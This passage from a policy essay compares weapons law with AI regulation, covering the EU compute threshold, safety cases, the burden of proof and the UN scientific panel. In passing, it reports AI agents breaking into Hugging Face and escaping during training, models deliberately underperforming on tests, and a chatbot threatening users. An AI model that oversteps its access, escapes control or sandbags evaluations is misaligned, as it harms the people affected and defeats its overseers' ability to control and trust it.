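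Two days later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. IT之家 reports that developers must now support their work with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and provide stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI acknowledges that this will slow its releases. A safety case places the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed, but the protection it gives depends on the company's willingness to reject weak ones.

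### The European Union's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can estimate the number of operations before testing the model. The developer of a model that poses a systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

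A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption would apply.

Compute is easier to check than danger, just as Belgian officials can more easily show that a shell contains uranium than that its dust makes people ill. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger. If engineers could train an equally capable model with half the compute, it would need only 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. A badly trained model could exceed the threshold without being able to do much.

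The Act provides for models that the threshold wrongly includes and for those it wrongly leaves out. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can present a substantiated argument that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not convinced, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. After six months, a provider with new, detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

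The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. As with the chemical weapons lists, a single government cannot veto the change. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold.

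These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

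Developers therefore work with both legal limits and limits of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those of the AI Act, including compute thresholds, while the company's own capability thresholds do not depend on compute. A legal limit is harder for a company to weaken when a competitor moves ahead, but the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless expects providers of the largest models to manage risks from the start of training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the September escape happened during training, so both incidents took place at the stage where it is least certain that the Act applies.

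## What carries over from weapons law to AI, and what does not

Weapons law mostly weighs harm against military advantage, but rules for AI also have to account for its benefits to the public, including patients whose breast cancer a radiologist found earlier with the help of AI. A state that gives up cluster munitions loses some firepower, whereas giving up general-purpose AI would deprive its doctors, programmers and students of software that many of them use every day. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up, reports that over a billion people use conversational AI each week.

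### General rules and liability

The nearest AI counterpart to the rule against unnecessary suffering is the law of negligence. In many countries, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, even from products that no legislature has named. What counts as foreseeable changes with the evidence, as does a commander's estimate of the harm that "may be expected" from an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, a developer could hardly claim that such an escape was unforeseeable.

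Courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, and the victim must then trace the harm to a particular model. A judgment is also worth little if the harm is too large for the company to pay for.

The phrase "of a nature to cause" carries over least well from weapons law to AI. A shell does much the same thing to everyone it hits, whereas the effects of a general-purpose model depend on who uses it, which tools it can access and what safeguards surround it. The UN panel therefore wants evaluators to assess the whole system in use, including its tools and users. Greenwood observed that lawyers rarely condemn a weapon with plausible lawful uses, and this applies even more strongly to AI because practically every model has harmless uses. A general rule could govern how carefully companies build and release models, but it would rarely make a model itself unlawful.

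Liability can also discourage people from recording evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email reporting a design flaw may later help the other side in court. The paper proposes requiring developers to document risks and letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. An army that never studies the dust from its shells similarly avoids creating evidence that could be used against it.

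### Reviews after release

Testing a model before release is something like a first weapons review. A second review probably matters more for a model than for a shell, because users can make an old model more dangerous by connecting it to better tools or finding better ways to instruct it. Reviewers would need incident reports, information about how people use the model, and the power to restrict the model. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy.

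Test results for AI models are also harder to trust than those for the M85 bomblet, because a model may detect that it is being tested. The panel warns that models could then deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities.

If a shell fails a second review, an army can lock away its remaining stock. A company can switch off an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights, it cannot get the copies back. Other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot see what they do with it. Reviewers can still warn people about such a model after its release, but they can prevent copies from spreading only if they review it beforehand.

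But a rule against publishing weights would deprive people of real benefits. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patients' data there, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Regulators worry that published weights cannot be withdrawn, but this is one of the reasons people want these models.

### Purposes and lists

The EU's AI Act partly resembles the chemical treaty, which bans by purpose and keeps separate lists. The Act prohibits certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and separately lists high-risk uses. The European Commission can add to that list without a new act of parliament.

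A ban on harmful purposes works well against a person who uses AI to design a nerve agent, which the chemical treaty already forbids. But it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because nobody had asked them to attack it. Inspectors can infer a chemical's purpose from its quantity, but they would lose a clue of this kind with AI, because a company may run the same model for customers who write poems and customers who write malware.

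Lists of dangerous AI capabilities would also go out of date sooner than lists of chemicals. The first change to the chemical lists, made after the Salisbury poisoning, took about 20 months from proposal to entry into force. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow to between 7 and 32 times its starting value in 20 months. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, but a list that named particular abilities or test scores could be obsolete before it took effect. States could copy the voting rule for the chemical lists, which gives no single government a veto, but they would need to allow much less time for each step.

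### Making developers prove that a model is safe

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on them. The panel reports that government experts mainly see the test data companies choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on the companies' goodwill. A regulator who had to prove a model was dangerous would need help from the company selling it. If the company had to prove the model was safe, it would gain nothing by withholding reassuring results.

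If an AI developer had to prove its model safe, it could still withhold alarming test results. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A reversed burden of proof would therefore require independent testers with access to the model. It would also require a stated level of risk that the evidence must rule out.

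Safety cases and the approval of medicines are the nearest existing examples of requiring a developer to prove its product safe. A drug company can test its product on patients with a particular disease, but nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything people might do with it. A workable rule would require evidence about a few named dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it might leave only the richest companies able to pay for the tests, in an industry that a handful of firms already dominate. In the Oslo Process, a government that could not justify an exemption for its cluster munitions lost a weapon, whereas a developer's failure to prove its case would deprive people of a tool that might have done them no harm.

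### How much evidence should come before rules

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

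That year, Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist, and 16 co-authors argued more generally that policymakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting measures that are hard to reverse. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. If a would-be poisoner could find the same instructions in a library, restricting the model would protect nobody. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was an attempt to measure marginal risk, since the comparison group had internet access.

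Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 28%. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the article's argument.

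Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules, which resemble requirements for nutrition labels, govern how developers go about their work. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 such rules, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

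They call the cost of registering a model practically negligible. That seems right, but the cost of independently assessing every new model seems less negligible. Process rules also leave open what should happen if the evidence turns out to be alarming. Weapons reviewers had plenty of data on uranium munitions by 2012, but someone still had to decide how much harm would be too much.

The two sides had moved closer together by 2025. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 co-authors also asked how policy could help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, accepted that evidence can include well-founded predictions, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage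 without seeing one explode. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These are process rules, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about measures that would stop a company from building or releasing something.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by many governments, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. The dilemma is more serious for AI than for most weapons. Researchers studied the same uranium rounds for decades, and each new result added to the previous ones, whereas the biology trial tested models that newer ones soon surpassed.

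Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of acting on forecasts at all. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" because there are no past cases to check them against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit and recover from harm whether or not a given forecast comes true. For example, governments could help hospitals fix flaws in their software, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on who may build powerful models will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would make a single failure more damaging.

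Resilience protects people even from developers who ignore every rule. It also gives defenders a reason to want capable models, which have already helped find flaws in the Firefox browser. But a hospital may take years to replace old software while attackers' tools improve in months, and resilience helps least against a disaster from which society could not recover. States that joined the cluster munitions treaty agreed to clear unexploded bomblets and help victims, which made villages more resilient, but they also banned the weapon.

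### A prohibition until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it, to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right.

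A ban on superintelligence would take effect before anyone has shown that such a system exists. It would also reverse the burden of proof, because it would stay in force until those who wanted to build superintelligence had convinced everyone else. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* emphasises that AI tools could still help people flourish. The laser protocol made a similar distinction when it left rangefinders and guided bombs legal. But negotiators in 1995 could examine a blinding laser, whereas developers might not know that a model was superintelligent until they had trained it. A ban on development would therefore need an earlier limit, perhaps on computing power or particular abilities, and would probably prohibit some useful AI. Governments would also have to give up a technology that might have great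 military value, while no army believed that blinding lasers did.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Its participants know the subject, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. Many of the judges would therefore work for companies that wanted the ban lifted.

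A consensus also measures agreement rather than risk. Suppose 95 of 100 experts see no danger in a proposed system and five think it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Most people would call this a broad consensus. But a government that gave every expert equal weight would put the chance of catastrophe at 2.5%, far more than any regulator accepts from a nuclear power station. The government would therefore have to ask the experts whether the risk is below a maximum acceptable level.

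It is also unclear what evidence could justify lifting the ban. Researchers could not experiment on superintelligence without building it, so they would have to test control methods on weaker systems and argue that the results would apply to superintelligence. The statement does not oblige anyone to do this work, so it lacks one element of a provisional restriction. Its supporters can reply that nobody should build such a system if nobody can show how to control it. That position is coherent, but they would then have to defend a ban that could last indefinitely.

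The second condition, public support, is easier to measure. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Question wording can shift such results considerably, and the statement doesn't specify which countries' publics would have to agree.

Proposals from 2026 would slow or interrupt development without banning a whole class of AI. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on 21 September, 22 countries adopted a declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway had promoted. The declaration called on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI had already interrupted its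 work after the intrusions by its agents.

| Approach | What triggers action | Who judges | What allows development to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing further: the ban would apply from the start | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Declaration by 22 countries | A model crosses a capability threshold | States, possibly with help from a new institution | Left to the states that meet |
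| OpenAI's pauses | An incident or a worrying test result | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in its new controls |

OpenAI could stop within hours because it needed nobody's agreement, but its decision did not bind its competitors. An international institution could in principle cover all of them. However, a duty to meet is much weaker than a duty to pause, and 22 countries are a small minority of the UN's 193 members. The declaration is closer to the procedure for updating the chemical lists than to a ban. Its main difficulty would be timing, since diplomats might need several months to arrange a meeting and the model might already be on sale by then.

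A pause is also of limited use if nobody learns anything during it. OpenAI used its summer pause to build monitoring and design new tests. An agreed international pause would need similar work, with results that governments could see. Otherwise, they would face the same uncertainty when the pause ended.

### Whether the UN panel could certify a change in the evidence

A government that tied a rule to scientific findings would need somebody to announce when those findings changed. The UN's scientific panel on AI is an obvious candidate. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and appointed its members, who come from 37 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

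The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern them, and warned that developers set their own risk thresholds without standardised tests or outside verification. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, told reporters the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That requirement makes the findings more credible, but it could delay recognition of a new danger while experts still disagree.

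The panel can work quickly when it has a single event to examine. On 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it issued *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on what the attack revealed about human control of AI. According to the brief, scientists had long expected a loss of control to require an AI system with a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded that stopping this attack did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents.

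It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. Schmitt and Coble's argument about uranium rounds was less careful, because it treated a lack of contrary evidence as reassuring. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that Bengio, the other co-chair, distinguished at the launch between what scientists know about AI's risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. A useful certificate would have to state whether the knowledge or the extrapolation had changed.

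The panel's mandate would probably allow it to certify that the evidence on some danger had become stronger. Its reports may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and such a certificate would not tell governments what to do. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so a government could not delete an inconvenient one.

The UN panel's conclusions on AI would have no legal effect unless a law or treaty referred to them. The OPCW scientific board's findings influenced the 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs because the parties already had a treaty to interpret and a conference that could vote. The UN panel reports to a dialogue among governments. It also depends on evidence held by companies it has no power to inspect. One of its members, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Her expertise is valuable, but if the panel's findings could trigger restrictions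 on her employer, its members would need stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

The panel cannot help with the dispute over autonomous weapons, because the General Assembly limited it to non-military uses of AI. That limit also excludes the military side of chemical and biological risks, although the experiments needed to assess whether AI helps people make a virus may be the same for soldiers and terrorists.

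The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. In July 2026, the panel listed how much AI helps non-state groups seeking biological weapons among the questions it could not yet answer with confidence. If it can answer this one in 2027, governments will have a public, dated record that the evidence has changed, but no treaty will oblige them to act on it.
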